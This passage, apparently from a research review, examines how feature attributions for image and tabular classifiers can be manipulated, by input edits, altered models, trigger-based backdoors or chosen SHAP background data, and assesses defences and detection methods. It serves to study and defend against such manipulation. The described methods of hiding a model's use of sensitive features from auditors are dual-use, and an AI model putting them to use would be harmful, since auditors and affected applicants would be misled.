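High curvature makes a large change possible, but the attacker still has to find an edit that achieves it. Images allow more such edits than tables do. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers. If they run from 0 to 1, changing each by 0.01 is hard to see but moves the input a Euclidean distance of 3.9. The same change to each of 12 columns in a table moves the input only 0.035. A photograph can also be changed in far more directions without much effect on the output.

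Attributions for decision trees can also jump, even though the trees' gradients are zero almost everywhere. Suppose a lender's model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or owes more than £10,000, and the baseline is an applicant with neither problem. For someone with a missed payment and debts of £9,999, Shapley values correctly give the missed payment all the credit for the refusal. If the debts rise to £10,001, the prediction stays the same, but the Shapley values correctly give each feature half the credit, because either one is now enough for a refusal.

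### Why averaging along a path is not a complete remedy

Integrated Gradients handles the sine example well. With a baseline of zeros, B's score is sin(1000B)/1000, which is the amount the ripple adds to the output. Moving B from 0 to 0.0016 therefore changes its score by only 0.001. The ripple's steep positive and negative slopes largely cancel when the method averages them along the path.

But they don't cancel if the path runs along the ripple instead of across it. One example is the model A + sin(1000(B − C))/1000 at A = B = C = 1, again with a baseline of zeros. B and C are equal all along the straight line from the baseline, so the slopes, and therefore the scores, are (1, 1, −1). Moving B to 1.0031 changes the output by only 0.00004, but the scores for B and C shrink from 1 and −1 to about 0.01 and −0.01, while A's score stays at 1.

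Completeness doesn't prevent this, because it fixes only the total of the scores. The scores of B and C nearly cancel both before and after the change, so the total hardly changes. An attacker can look for edits that shift attribution between features like this. Noppel also lists Integrated Gradients among the methods affected by the noisy, scattered gradients of deep networks.

### Results for images and security data

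Baniecki and Biecek credit Ghorbani, Abid and Zou with the first attack of this kind, published in 2019. It used the gradients of image classifiers to find small image edits that kept the predicted class but could drastically change gradient-based attributions.

Attacks on tables of security data have been much less successful. Mia and Pritom (2025), in *Explainable but Vulnerable*, tested six published attacks on data about phishing, malware, network intrusions and fraudulent online shops. Two of the attacks changed only the record being explained, and a user with no access to the model's parameters could in principle attempt either.

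One of these two searched for edits to bring the SHAP scores closer to a chosen target. In a malware example, the rank correlation between the original and altered scores was still 0.92, and most of the changes were low-ranked features swapping places with their neighbours. In the other cases, the correlation was between 0.95 and 1. The search also produced unrealistic records, with some values far higher than any in the original data.

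The other attack targeted Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT. It counted as a success if the prediction stayed the same and the explanation came close to the target explanation. It failed on all 50 records from each of three datasets and succeeded on 8 per cent of the records from the fourth. The paper that introduced the attack had reported a success rate of at least 97.5 per cent on a malware dataset. Mia and Pritom had to rebuild the attack without the original code, so their version may have been weaker. Their definition of success is also a poor measure of harm. In the successful case they show, the attack barely changed the ranking, with a correlation of 0.975 between the rankings before and after. It also gave a website's domain name a fractional number of characters, which no real record could contain.

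These results suggest that an intruder would find it hard to control the explanation of an alert by editing a single record. But each dataset had at most 29 features after preparation, and the attacks could change only the numerical ones. In the same study, attackers who controlled the model or the data behind the explanation hid chosen features far more reliably.

How much the attribution changes also depends on the explanation method. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (2026) reports that an attack preserving the predicted label changed LIME's explanations more than those of XSEC, a classifier that produces its own explanations.

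*Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (Rajhans and Khawarev, 2026) found signs of instability in classifiers made of decision trees. It tested random forests, which average many trees, and XGBoost, which adds trees one after another to correct earlier errors, on four datasets of phishing and network traffic. The attack changed each feature by up to 0.3 standard deviations and used only the model's outputs. It was meant to change the predictions but mostly failed on XGBoost. On phishing data, accuracy averaged over all sizes of change was 98.0 per cent, compared with 98.1 per cent without the attack.

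The SHAP scores still moved. Rajhans and Khawarev summarised this movement in an index. They divided the average movement at each size of change by the movement at the largest size, averaged the results and subtracted that average from 1. The index is 0.5 if the scores move in proportion to the change in the input, and near 0 if the smallest change moves them almost as far as the largest. XGBoost scored between 0.056 and 0.159, and random forests between 0.140 and 0.287. With the ten sizes they used, the index is 0.056 if the scores move as far at the smallest non-zero change, about 0.03 standard deviations, as at the largest. Such early jumps are plausible for trees, because a feature only has to cross a threshold, as in the example with debts of £10,001.

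Rajhans and Khawarev conclude that an attack too weak to fool the classifier can still mislead an analyst. Their index doesn't support this, because it divides by the largest movement and so discards that movement's size. Scores that jump by 0.001 and stay there get the same index as scores that jump by 1. The comparison between the two kinds of model is also uncertain, since most of the values come from a single run. When they repeated the runs on one dataset, the gap between the models was well within the random variation. They also didn't require the altered records to be possible in real traffic, where the number of packets limits the number of bytes.

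### CLIP heatmaps

CLIP is a family of models that measure how well a picture matches a piece of text. To explain a match, software can compare each patch of the picture with the text and show the results as a heatmap. In *Right Predictions, Misleading Explanations*, Babadi and Karimipour (2026) edited photographs so that the heatmap highlighted an irrelevant part of the scene. In one example, the prediction remained "bench", but the highlighted region moved from the bench to its surroundings.

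The attack needs the model's gradients, which anyone can compute for CLIP because its parameters are public. The overlap between the lists of highest-scoring patches before and after the attack measures its effect. This overlap is the number of patches in both lists divided by the number in either, so an unchanged list has an overlap of 1. The ranges below cover three versions of CLIP, and the last column converts each overlap into the approximate share of top patches that stayed in the list.

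| Photographs | Overlap | Top patches that remained |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.45–0.55 | 62–71 per cent |
| MS-COCO | 0.56–0.61 | 71–76 per cent |
| Flickr30k | 0.73–0.87 | 84–93 per cent |

The effect was much weaker on Flickr30k, where the attack replaced at most about one in six of the top patches. Even on ImageNet, well over half of the top patches stayed in the list. These changes are considerable for a reader who relies on the heatmap, but too small to support the paper's claim that an attacker can manipulate explanations arbitrarily.

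It is also unclear how much of the movement came from the part of the attack designed to cause it. When Babadi and Karimipour left out the main term for moving the heatmap, the overlap was 0.72, compared with 0.79 for the full attack. A lower overlap means more movement, so the attack moved the heatmap more without that term, although they claim the opposite. They didn't test random noise of the same strength, which would have shown how much the top patches move without any attack.

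The evidence that the predictions stayed the same also has a weakness. In the main results, no probability changed by more than 0.004 on average, but in this setup a change that small can be enough to change the prediction. When Babadi and Karimipour ran ordinary attacks that did change the prediction, the largest change in any probability was only 0.0014 to 0.0061. Only a direct count of changed labels would show whether the predictions stayed the same. They report the labels for two examples, and neither changed.

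The edited photographs also had some effect on versions of CLIP other than the one used to make them. The overlap was 0.44 to 0.58 on the version used to make them and 0.59 to 0.86 on the others. An attacker without access to a private model might therefore get part of the effect by working on a similar public one. Example pictures suggest that RISE heatmaps changed as well, but those heatmaps were already blurred and imprecise on the unedited photographs.

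### Is the method or the model unstable?

In the sine example, the gradient describes the model correctly at every point. It changes because the model's response to B changes, so an engineer could make the gradient stable only by changing the model. Baniecki and Biecek similarly conclude from the work of Ghorbani and colleagues that image explanations are fragile because the networks themselves are fragile.

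Kiourti, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robustness*, argue that attribution methods score poorly on many tests because of the model's faults. The tests count two inputs as similar if they look alike or are numerically close, but the model may treat them very differently. When the researchers added faint random noise to a photograph, the network misclassified about half the noisy copies, and with slightly more noise it misclassified 85 per cent. Even tests that exclude misclassified copies usually don't account for how much the model's output has changed within the same class. If it has changed a lot, a faithful attribution should change too.

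Their alternative is output similarity-based robustness, which they compute for one image at a time:

1. Train an image generator to produce variants of the image that look similar, belong to the same predicted class and have a similar logit for that class.
2. Compute an attribution for the original and for each variant.
3. Average the distance between the original attribution and the others. A smaller average means a more robust method.

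Kiourti and colleagues compared this metric with older ones on handwritten digits, small colour photographs and chest X-rays. For each dataset they trained one network well and another badly. On the photographs, the two networks were 83.9 and 56.9 per cent accurate. For these networks, an older metric, which compares attributions for nearby training images, ranked Integrated Gradients last on the good network and fourth on the bad one. The new metric ranked the methods in the same order on both networks in every comparison.

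They take this consistency as evidence that the metric measures the method rather than the model. A simpler possible explanation is that some methods always produce larger scores than others. The formula doesn't adjust for scale, so multiplying all of a method's scores by ten makes it look ten times less robust, even though its rankings are just as stable. This alone could keep the order of the methods the same.

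The test also defines similar outputs loosely, allowing the logit to differ by up to 5. In a two-class model, a fall of 5 can lower a probability from 0.999 to 0.87 if the other logit stays the same. *Beyond Detection Accuracy* (2026), a study of intrusion detection, sets a stricter condition. It accepts an altered record only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's confidence changes by no more than 0.05. It also keeps the edits within limits based on real data.

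Even a test that required identical outputs wouldn't fully answer the objection. The applicants with debts of £9,999 and £10,001 get the same output from the lender's model, but for different reasons, so their attributions should differ. The test would count this difference against the method. Kiourti and colleagues are right that older tests mix up two kinds of instability, but their metric separates them only when the model's reasons change along with its output.

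A method can also be stable because it overlooks real changes. In their tests, SmoothGrad was the second most robust method but had the lowest faithfulness, while Integrated Gradients and gradient times input were less robust and more faithful. The sine example shows how this can happen. If SmoothGrad adds noise much wider than the ripple, B scores about 0 whatever its value. That score describes the effect of large changes to B well but the effect of tiny changes poorly. However, the faithfulness measure replaced many pixels at once with a baseline value, so it has the same problem with off-distribution inputs as other removal tests.

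### How much has the attribution changed?

The answer also depends on how researchers compare two attributions, because the same result can look like a serious weakness or near-perfect stability. For one version of CLIP, Babadi and Karimipour report an overlap of 0.44 between the top patches before and after the attack, and a rank correlation of 0.78 over all patches. A third measure, which compares the scores as two distributions over the picture, gave 0.99, where 1 means no change.

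The third measure stays high because CLIP spreads its scores quite evenly, so a small shift in them can reorder the patches without changing the distribution much. Ranking measures have the opposite problem, because a tiny edit can swap two neighbouring pixels that score 0.301 and 0.300 although the heatmap looks the same. Kiourti and colleagues cite earlier work that criticises ranking measures as unfair for similar reasons. For a security analyst who reads only the first five features beside an alert, the overlap of the top five is still the most relevant measure, as long as the analyst can also see when the fifth and sixth scores are nearly equal.

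## Can whoever controls the model or the reference data choose what the attribution shows?

Whoever controls the model or the reference data can, to a large extent, choose what the attribution shows. Real inputs fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, and a developer can change how a model behaves in the rest of that space without affecting its accuracy. Most attribution methods depend on this behaviour, so the developer can change the attributions. Someone who supplies the background data for SHAP can change the scores without changing the model.

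### Why accurate predictions leave the gradient free

Almost every possible arrangement of pixels looks like noise. A realistic photograph can change into another realistic one in relatively few independent ways, such as a change in the light or the position of an object. Let d be the number of these realistic directions and D the number of values in the input. Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, make the common assumption about images that d is much smaller than D. Because the training data vary only in the d realistic directions, training determines how the model's output changes in those directions but leaves the other D − d almost undetermined.

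They prove that for any classifier and any chosen attribution t, a second classifier exists that gives the same output on all realistic inputs but has a gradient close to t. If the slopes gᵢ of the second classifier and the chosen scores tᵢ all lie between −0.5 and 0.5, then

(1/D) × Σᵢ (gᵢ − tᵢ)² ≤ d/D.

In the unrealistic directions, the slopes can match the chosen scores exactly. In each of the d realistic directions, the squared difference is at most 1, which gives the bound. The theorem also covers gradient times input and the ε variant of layer-wise relevance propagation. The identical columns g and z from earlier are an example with d = 1 and D = 2.

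The theorem is much stronger for images than for tables. If a colour photograph with 150,528 values had 150 realistic directions, the average squared error would be at most 0.001, so the map could show almost anything. In a table with 12 columns that vary independently, d/D is 1 and the theorem guarantees nothing.

The theorem doesn't show that a real network can learn to be the second classifier, so Anders and colleagues also altered networks that classify small pictures of digits, clothing and objects. Their target was an attribution map in the shape of the number 42, which had nothing to do with the pictures. The altered networks' maps had a structural similarity to the target of about 0.8, where 1 means identical, and classification accuracy changed by about 0.2 per cent. The original and altered networks had similar maps when the researchers kept only the part of each attribution that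 lay in the realistic directions, which supports their explanation of the cause.

The same freedom also affects unaltered models. Anders and colleagues argue that an ordinary network's slopes in the unrealistic directions are essentially random, which would help explain why gradient maps are so noisy.

### Why LIME and SHAP are exposed

LIME and SHAP don't need gradients, but they run the model on artificial inputs, many of them unrealistic. In the earlier loan example, every real applicant has both a missed payment and an overdraft, or neither. Suppose a model outputs 1 for applicants with both and 0 for those with neither. Let p be its output for someone with only a missed payment, and q its output for someone with only an overdraft. With interventional replacement, the Shapley values for an applicant with both are

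missed payment: ¼(1 + p − q)
overdraft: ¼(1 + q − p).

The lender's original model has p = 1 and q = 0, so the scores are ½ and 0. But p and q never affect a real decision, so a model with other values for them would make the same decision about every applicant and have different scores, though they would still total ½. This is why many proposed remedies make the artificial inputs more realistic.

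### Who supplies the background data

SHAP scores also depend on the background data. *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components* (2019) shows that the scores computed against a set of background records are the average of the scores computed against each record alone. Changing the mix of records therefore changes the scores.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) shows how the background data affects the scores, using a model that adds up its features. Each feature's score is its value minus its average in the background data. Suppose two features have the values 1 and 6. With a background of zeros, they score 1 and 6. If the background values are spread evenly between 0 and 10, the average is 5 and the scores become −4 and 1. Both sets of scores are correct for their backgrounds, but if the ranking ignores signs, the first feature moves from second place to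 first.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) treats the background data as part of what SHAP estimates. Even replacing the full set of records with a few typical ones, a common way to save time, changes the quantity being estimated. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) says that users need access to the background data to interpret the scores. Without it, a refused applicant can't tell whether a low score for postcode means the model hardly uses postcodes or the lender chose an unusual comparison group.

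*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of background data matters little as long as the data have the same distribution as the training data. This is reassuring for a developer who can check the match, but an outsider usually can't. A supplier who wants a particular result also has a reason to provide data that don't match. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) notes a similar problem in fairness audits, where a company can mislead auditors by publishing a biased sample of its decisions as proof of fairness.

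### What researchers have demonstrated

The survey by Baniecki and Biecek covers examples of control over the model and over the reference data. Slack and colleagues hid models' use of sensitive features, such as race, from LIME and SHAP. Laberge and colleagues shifted SHAP scores by choosing which background data to use. Viering and colleagues made Grad-CAM produce misleading heatmaps when the input contained a particular pattern, called a trigger.

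Manipulation that depends on a trigger is especially hard for an auditor to detect, because the model can give correct predictions and normal heatmaps on ordinary images. Noppel also shows that such attacks can hide signs of a manipulated prediction that would otherwise appear in the heatmap. A security team that inspects heatmaps to find manipulated models could therefore miss them.

Control of the training data alone seems to give much less power. Noppel describes one published attack of this kind as resource-intensive and limited to a few inputs. In a student project he reports, altering all the training data changed a model's explanations in some settings, but using a different graphics card or order of training examples made the attack fail.

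### Methods that fail together

Comparing several attribution methods doesn't reliably expose an altered model. Anders and colleagues misled the plain gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with one altered network. All three methods use the model's slopes, so they have the same weakness.

Manipulating one attribution method can also distort others. Bhalla, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Discriminative Feature Attributions*, trained image classifiers whose input gradients highlighted irrelevant pixels in the top left corner. The classifiers were as accurate as ordinary ones. The training targeted only the input gradients, but SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps also became uninterpretable.

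Bhalla and colleagues could measure the damage because they knew which pixels mattered. One dataset contained a large digit on a coloured background with smaller digits as distractions. The other consisted of chest X-rays with a faint patch of noise on every healthy image. The ordinary classifier relied entirely on that patch, since its accuracy fell from 100 per cent to 0 when the patch appeared on the pneumonia images instead. The table gives the overlap between the top-ranked pixels and the pixels that mattered, where 1 is a perfect match:

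| Method | Digits, ordinary model | Digits, altered model | X-rays, ordinary model | X-rays, altered model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.117 | 0.002 | 0.017 | 0.000 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.252 | 0.158 | 0.045 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.295 | 0.040 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| FullGrad | 0.389 | 0.333 | 0.528 | 0.004 |

FullGrad combines the gradient at the input with gradients from inside the network. It held up fairly well on the digits but failed completely on the X-rays. The X-ray results for the other three methods are weak evidence about the alteration's effect, because those methods had already missed the patch in the ordinary model.

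### Removal tests on altered models

Bhalla and colleagues also removed pixels from the altered models' inputs, starting with the lowest-ranked, and measured accuracy, which stays high when the ranking is good. The gradient methods did much worse on the altered models than on the ordinary ones, so the test detected a problem with the rankings.

It could do so because a slope measures the effect of a tiny change, while removing an input is a large change. In the earlier example A + sin(1000B)/1000, A and B have equal slopes at B = 0, but no change to B can move the output by more than 0.002. A developer who alters only the slopes gives the corner pixels a high rank without making the prediction depend on them.

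A removal test offers less protection if the developer has altered the model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs, because the test itself uses such inputs. If LIME and the test replace features in the same way, the behaviour that misleads LIME can also make its ranking pass. In the loan example, a model with p = 0 and q = 1 ranks the overdraft first. Setting only the overdraft to 0 lowers the output from 1 to 0, while setting only the missed payment to 0 leaves it at 1. The ranking passes the test and correctly describes this model. But no real applicant has one problem without the other, so the result doesn't show which of the two drives real decisions.

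### Traces of an alteration

An altered model may behave less consistently on artificial inputs than on real ones. Carmichael and Scheirer (2022), in *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers*, look for this difference. Their method checks whether each decision agrees with the model's decisions on the most similar real cases, then compares the results for real and artificial inputs. It needs only the model's decisions and a sample of real records. These are the differences they found on three datasets about reoffending, credit and crime rates:

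| Explanation method | Ordinary models | Altered models |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.07 to 0.11 | 0.12 to 0.30 |
| SHAP | −0.05 to 0.00 | 0.12 to 0.25 |

With SHAP, any cut-off between 0.00 and 0.12 separates the two groups. With LIME, the cut-off must be between 0.11 and 0.12, and an auditor who chose 0.10 in advance would wrongly accuse an honest company. LIME's range is narrow because its artificial inputs are often so unlike real data that even an ordinary model responds to them oddly.

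Hiding a feature from SHAP also changed some real decisions. On the credit data, the altered model's decisions differed from those of the discriminatory model it was meant to conceal on 17 per cent of real records. When the feature was hidden from LIME instead, decisions never differed on more than about 1 per cent of records. An auditor could detect these differences only with access to the original model.

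Comparing two versions of a model on each decision is stricter than comparing their accuracy, because two models that are each right 95 per cent of the time can disagree on up to 10 per cent of cases. Noppel therefore distinguishes altered models that only match the original's accuracy from those that also reproduce its individual decisions. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that an alteration aimed at individual explanations can also affect the model's overall behaviour, which is another possible sign of the alteration.

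Traces of manipulation in the background data can be harder to find. Laberge and colleagues chose records that shifted the SHAP scores while trying to keep the sample's distribution close to that of the full data, so comparing averages might reveal nothing. More generally, *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) reports that no detection method can completely eliminate fairwashing, the use of explanations to make an unfair model look fair. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) concludes more narrowly from theoretical work that manipulation limits what any explanation produced after training can guarantee, but that auditing explanations can still be useful.

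### How much of the evidence comes from small tables

Baniecki and Biecek list the data behind each published attack. This table groups the main ones:

| Claim | Data used |
|---|---|
| A model can hide a sensitive feature from LIME and SHAP | tables on credit, reoffending and crime |
| Background data can shift SHAP scores | tables on heart disease, apartments, reoffending, income, bank customers and crime |
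| An altered network can have misleading heatmaps for all images | digits, clothing, small photographs and ImageNet |
| A trigger can produce a misleading heatmap | ImageNet, small photographs and traffic signs |

The first claim has the narrowest support. The classifiers were simple rules based on one or two features, whereas a real lender's model may combine dozens and pick up ethnic origin indirectly through several of them. The survey lists five defences against this attack, but all were tested on at least one of the same three datasets, so they add little evidence about larger models. Carmichael and Scheirer's detection margins have the same limitation. The attack they tested was also not designed to avoid their detector, and Baniecki and Biecek found no research on attackers who adapt to a defence.

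The image results are broader because they cover large photographs from ImageNet and several kinds of altered network. The argument about background data depends least on the experiments because it follows from the definition of SHAP.

### Could the same party mislead more simply?

A company that controls the whole system could invent the scores, or choose a convenient explanation from several valid ones, without altering the model. Baniecki and Biecek describe work by Le Merrer and Trédan on companies that explain each decision with a harmless-looking stand-in model. In those experiments, a user would have needed an impractical number of queries to notice. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) considers a platform that gives the auditor a compliant model and customers a discriminatory one.

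The objection holds for a lender that writes its own explanations and faces no outside check. In that case, whether the scores came from the model in use matters much more than how hard it is to alter a model, and should be established first.

But the party that supplies the model often doesn't compute the explanations. A hospital may buy a classifier and compute the heatmaps itself, so the vendor can't invent them but can still alter the classifier. In the setting Carmichael and Scheirer study, the auditor chooses the explanation method and the company doesn't know when the audit takes place. The company then gains nothing by making up scores, but it can still mislead the auditor by altering the model. The altered model would also pass a proof of correct computation, because the scores do come from the model in use.

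Simple deceptions can also be easier to catch. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues compared the answers given to an auditor with an independent source of the platform's decisions. On a table of incomes, they detected manipulation 70 per cent of the time when they used 127 of their 750 queries for these comparisons. The check works because the stand-in and the real model make different decisions. It would not detect an altered model in general use, because the auditor's answers would match the platform's decisions. Better checks against stand-ins could therefore make altered models more attractive to a dishonest company.

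Developers can also produce misleading attributions without meaning to deceive anyone. Some train models to highlight regions that experts have marked as relevant, hoping to stop the models from relying on the background. Noppel points out that this closely resembles deliberate manipulation of a model's explanations. The training may teach the model to use the right region, or it may only change the heatmap while the model keeps using the background.

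## Which defences make an attribution harder to manipulate?

Most defences aim to stop a small edit to the input from causing a large change in the scores. Developers can build or train a model so that its gradient changes more slowly, and users can average the scores or test them statistically. Other defences protect LIME and SHAP against a dishonest developer by making their artificial inputs more realistic. An attacker who knows about a defence can often adapt to it. Testing against an informed attacker therefore gives much stronger evidence that a defence works than testing against existing attacks.

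### Smoother activations

Dombrowski and colleagues proposed rounding off the joins in a ReLU network's output, where its gradient jumps, by replacing each ReLU with the softplus function,

softplus(z) = ln(1 + exp(βz)) / β,

where z is the unit's input and β controls how sharply the function bends. Its slope rises gradually from 0 to 1, and its curvature never exceeds β/4, which limits how fast the gradient can change.

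In the earlier function h = min(1, B + C) with C = 0.5, moving B from 0.4999 to 0.5001 changed B's slope from 1 to 0. With softplus in place of the ReLU and β = 10, the slope changes only from 0.50025 to 0.49975. But softplus also changes the output, which at B + C = 1 is 0.93 instead of 1, and in a deep network such differences build up from layer to layer.

Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, compared this defence with several others. They trained a ResNet50 network on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. For each image, they searched for the small edit that turned the gradient furthest with little change in the output. Sensitivity ranges from 0, when the gradient keeps its direction, to about 2. If the output stays the same, a sensitivity of 0.61 corresponds to a turn of about 36 degrees, and 0.10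 to about 6 degrees.

| Defence | Accuracy (per cent) | Sensitivity | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77 | 0.61 | ordinary |
| Softplus, swapped in after training | 10 | 0.00 | ordinary |
| Softplus from the start | 75 | 0.10 | ordinary |
| Penalty on the gradient | 84 | 0.11 | about four times as much |
| Adversarial training | 78 | 0.21 | an extra forward and backward pass per step |
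| Larger learning rate | 83 | 0.10 | ordinary |

The search ran directly on each defended network, so these results hold for an attacker with full access to the model. Softplus worked well when the network was trained with it. Swapping it in after training gave perfectly stable gradients but left the network with 10 per cent accuracy, which is no better than guessing among ten classes.

### Penalties and the learning rate

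A developer can also add a penalty to the training loss, the measure of error that training reduces. Noppel reports that Dombrowski and colleagues penalised curvature itself. Mehrpanah and colleagues tested a penalty on the size of the gradient. Both penalties require a lot of computation because training has to differentiate the network twice.

In 2019, Chen, Wu and colleagues proposed penalising changes in the attribution during training. Their method finds a damaging edit to each training image, then uses Integrated Gradients, with the original image as the baseline, to divide the resulting change in the loss among the pixels. The penalty is the sum of the absolute scores, so it also penalises edits that shift credit between features without changing the signed total.

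Mehrpanah and colleagues argue that a larger learning rate can have much of the same effect without extra computation. The learning rate η sets the size of each training step. Suppose the loss near a solution is cw²/2, where w is a parameter's distance from its best value and c is the curvature. Each step multiplies w by 1 − ηc, so w shrinks only if ηc is below 2. Training can settle wherever c is below 20 if η = 0.1, but only where c is below 4 if η = 0.5.

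This curvature describes how the loss responds to the parameters, whereas attributions depend on how the output responds to the input. The two are related because the first layer multiplies inputs by parameters, so a small change to either has a similar effect. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove a version of this link under idealised assumptions, including a smooth loss and training that has almost finished.

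The result is promising but needs confirmation. Sensitivity varied widely, averaging 0.61 with a spread of 0.5 in the undefended network and 0.10 with a spread of 0.2 in the defended one. The two networks differ only in learning rate, and the defended one was also more accurate, so a developer who tunes the learning rate for accuracy may already have much of the benefit. The tests were small-scale and used networks trained from scratch. For a vision transformer, sensitivity was already low and fell only from 0.11 to 0.07.

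A larger learning rate can even make attributions based on attention weights easier to manipulate. It tends to concentrate each head's attention on a few tokens, which lets the weights move further. An edit can move the weights by a distance of at most 0.28 if each of two tokens must get between 40 and 60 per cent of a head's attention, but by up to 1.41 if either token can get all of it. Mehrpanah and colleagues restored the benefit by using attention weights that don't have to add up to 1, but this requires retraining the transformer from scratch.

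### Adversarial training

In adversarial training, developers attack their own model during training and teach it to classify the altered inputs correctly. Explanation-aware adversarial training also includes attacks on the attribution and penalises the resulting changes. Noppel compared the two approaches on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, using Grad-CAM for attribution. The attacker had full access to the defended network and could change each colour value by about 3 per cent of its range.

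The table shows how often the attacker could make the heatmap look like a square while the prediction stayed the same. Seven people judged sample heatmaps to set the threshold for success. The explanation-aware networks had been trained on attacks of this general kind. Where the table gives a range, it covers training with and without a target heatmap.

| Training | Seconds per pass through the data | Successful attacks (per cent) |
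|---|---|---|
| Ordinary adversarial training, three versions | 91–96 | 0 |
| Explanation-aware TRADES | 589 | 0–3 |
| Explanation-aware MART | 606 | 33–69 |
| Explanation-aware PGD | 607 | 99–100 |
| Method of Chen, Wu and colleagues, adapted to Grad-CAM | 612 | 98–99 |

Ordinary adversarial training did at least as well in about a sixth of the time, although it didn't take the heatmaps into account. Noppel summarises the success rate against defended networks as about zero, but it was higher for some of the versions he tested.

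The failures depended on which attacks the networks had trained on. The versions that failed here allowed at most 2 per cent of attacks to succeed when trained on attacks that also changed the prediction. Noppel does not settle the reason, but one possibility is that an edit that preserves the prediction often makes the picture a clearer example of its class, so training on such pictures does little to help the network resist harmful edits. Consistent with this, the PGD version and the method of Chen, Wu and colleagues misclassified almost every image when trained on prediction-preserving attacks and tested on one that changed both the prediction and the heatmap.

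Two other defences, ATEX and CRC, train on mild or random changes instead of the most damaging ones. Neither prevented the attack. ATEX was also the slowest method in the comparison, at 757 seconds per pass.

The undefended networks classified about 92 per cent of ordinary photographs correctly. Explanation-aware training lowered this by 5 to 21 percentage points, and ordinary adversarial training often lowered it more. For a bank or hospital, such a loss could easily outweigh the benefit of a steadier heatmap. The evidence covers only one attribution method and one set of small pictures.

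### Averaging over noise or methods

SmoothGrad averages the scores over noisy copies of an input, which requires no retraining. Noppel tested SmoothGrad against an attacker who controls the model and has trained it to produce a false heatmap whenever a trigger appears in the picture. SmoothGrad slightly weakened an attack aimed at the plain gradient. When the attacker included SmoothGrad in the training, the heatmaps again matched the target closely, and accuracy stayed at about 90 per cent.

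Adding noise to the input before classification worked no better. The model's accuracy on ordinary pictures began to fall at a noise level of 0.25 standard deviations, but the attack's success rate didn't begin to fall until the noise reached 2.5 standard deviations.

Rieger and Hansen proposed in 2020 to average the heatmaps from several attribution methods, since an attack on one method often fails on another. When Noppel altered a network to mislead Grad-CAM, the average squared distance from the target heatmap was 0.04 for Grad-CAM but 2.3 for the plain gradient. Averaging the two heatmaps would dilute the false one. But a network altered to mislead the plain gradient, Grad-CAM and a related method together came within 0.05 of the target on all three.

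The weakness is general, although Rieger and Hansen averaged a different set of three methods. Averaging helps if the attacker doesn't know which methods the user will run. The user can keep the attacker from knowing by choosing methods at random, and the attacker probably can't prepare for all of them.

### Testing the scores statistically

An average can also hide how much the scores vary. *Is your explanation stable?* (Gan, Ji and colleagues, 2022) introduced MeTFA, which computes an attribution for several noisy copies of the input and tests each feature's median score. It marks a feature as important if the median is clearly above a threshold, unimportant if it is clearly below, and undecided otherwise.

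If a feature's median score were exactly at the threshold, each copy would have an even chance of scoring above it. The probability of at least nine out of ten copies doing so would be 11/1,024, or 1.1 per cent, and of at least eight, 5.5 per cent. At the usual 5 per cent level, nine high scores are therefore enough to call the feature important, but eight are not. The test works for any distribution of scores. But it treats each feature separately, so some of the 50,176 pixels in a typical picture may pass by chance.

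MeTFA can also produce a smoothed map by discarding the extreme scores for each pixel and averaging the rest. This reduced the variation in RISE maps under random noise by more than half, but it requires computing ten attributions instead of one. On the ordinary insertion and deletion tests, the smoothed maps did slightly worse for RISE and for ScoreCAM, a relative of Grad-CAM. RISE's deletion area, for example, rose from 0.155 to 0.177. For the third method tested, smoothing improved the insertion score but worsened the deletion score.

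Most of the gain in stability comes from averaging rather than from the test. With 50 copies, MeTFA reduced the variation in gradients on ResNet50 by about 74 per cent, while SmoothGrad, which only averages, reduced it by about 72 per cent, judging by the reported figures. The test's main advantage is that it shows which pixels are undecided.

Gan and colleagues report that MeTFA also helps against deliberate attacks, including some adapted to it. But its statistical guarantee doesn't cover these attacks, because MeTFA makes its noisy copies from whatever input it receives. If an attacker has already altered that input, the test results apply to the altered version.

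### Realistic samples for LIME and SHAP

Ghalebikesabi and colleagues draw SHAP's replacement values from records similar to the applicant's to stop a dishonest developer from exploiting unrealistic inputs. Mixing two similar records is less likely to produce an impossible one. Blesch and colleagues use knockoffs, synthetic values that preserve the correlations between columns, so that swapping a column for its knockoff leaves the data statistically unchanged. Carmichael and Scheirer use their detector, described earlier, to discard artificial inputs on which the model behaves abnormally.

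The loan example, in which every applicant has both a missed payment and an overdraft or neither, shows what these defences give up:

- The records most similar to an applicant with both problems also have both, so replacing values changes nothing and both features score 0.
- A knockoff of one column has to agree with the other column, which makes it an exact copy, so both features again score 0.
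- Screening removes applicants with only one of the problems, but only their predictions could show which feature the model uses.

The defences stop the developer from choosing the scores, but they also remove evidence that an honest audit would need. Less of that evidence is lost in real data, where correlations are rarely perfect. Even then, scores based on similar records compare the applicant only with similar people.

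The defences also leave room for attacks that change a model's probabilities without changing its decisions. LIME usually explains the probabilities, but people often judge a classifier only by its decisions. Noppel describes attacks of this kind that misled both LIME and SHAP. The attacker needed control of the model or, in one version, only of its training data. More realistic inputs don't rule out these attacks, because a model can report 0.55 instead of 0.95 for a real applicant and still make the same decision. Carmichael and Scheirer's detector would probably miss such a change, since it compares only decisions.

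### How randomised smoothing gives a guarantee

The defences described so far were tested against particular attacks, so a better attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no edit below a stated size can change a given part of the attribution, even if the attacker knows everything about the defence. Levine and colleagues gave an early version in 2019, which guarantees a minimum overlap between the top-ranked pixels before and after such an edit but doesn't identify which pixels will stay top-ranked.

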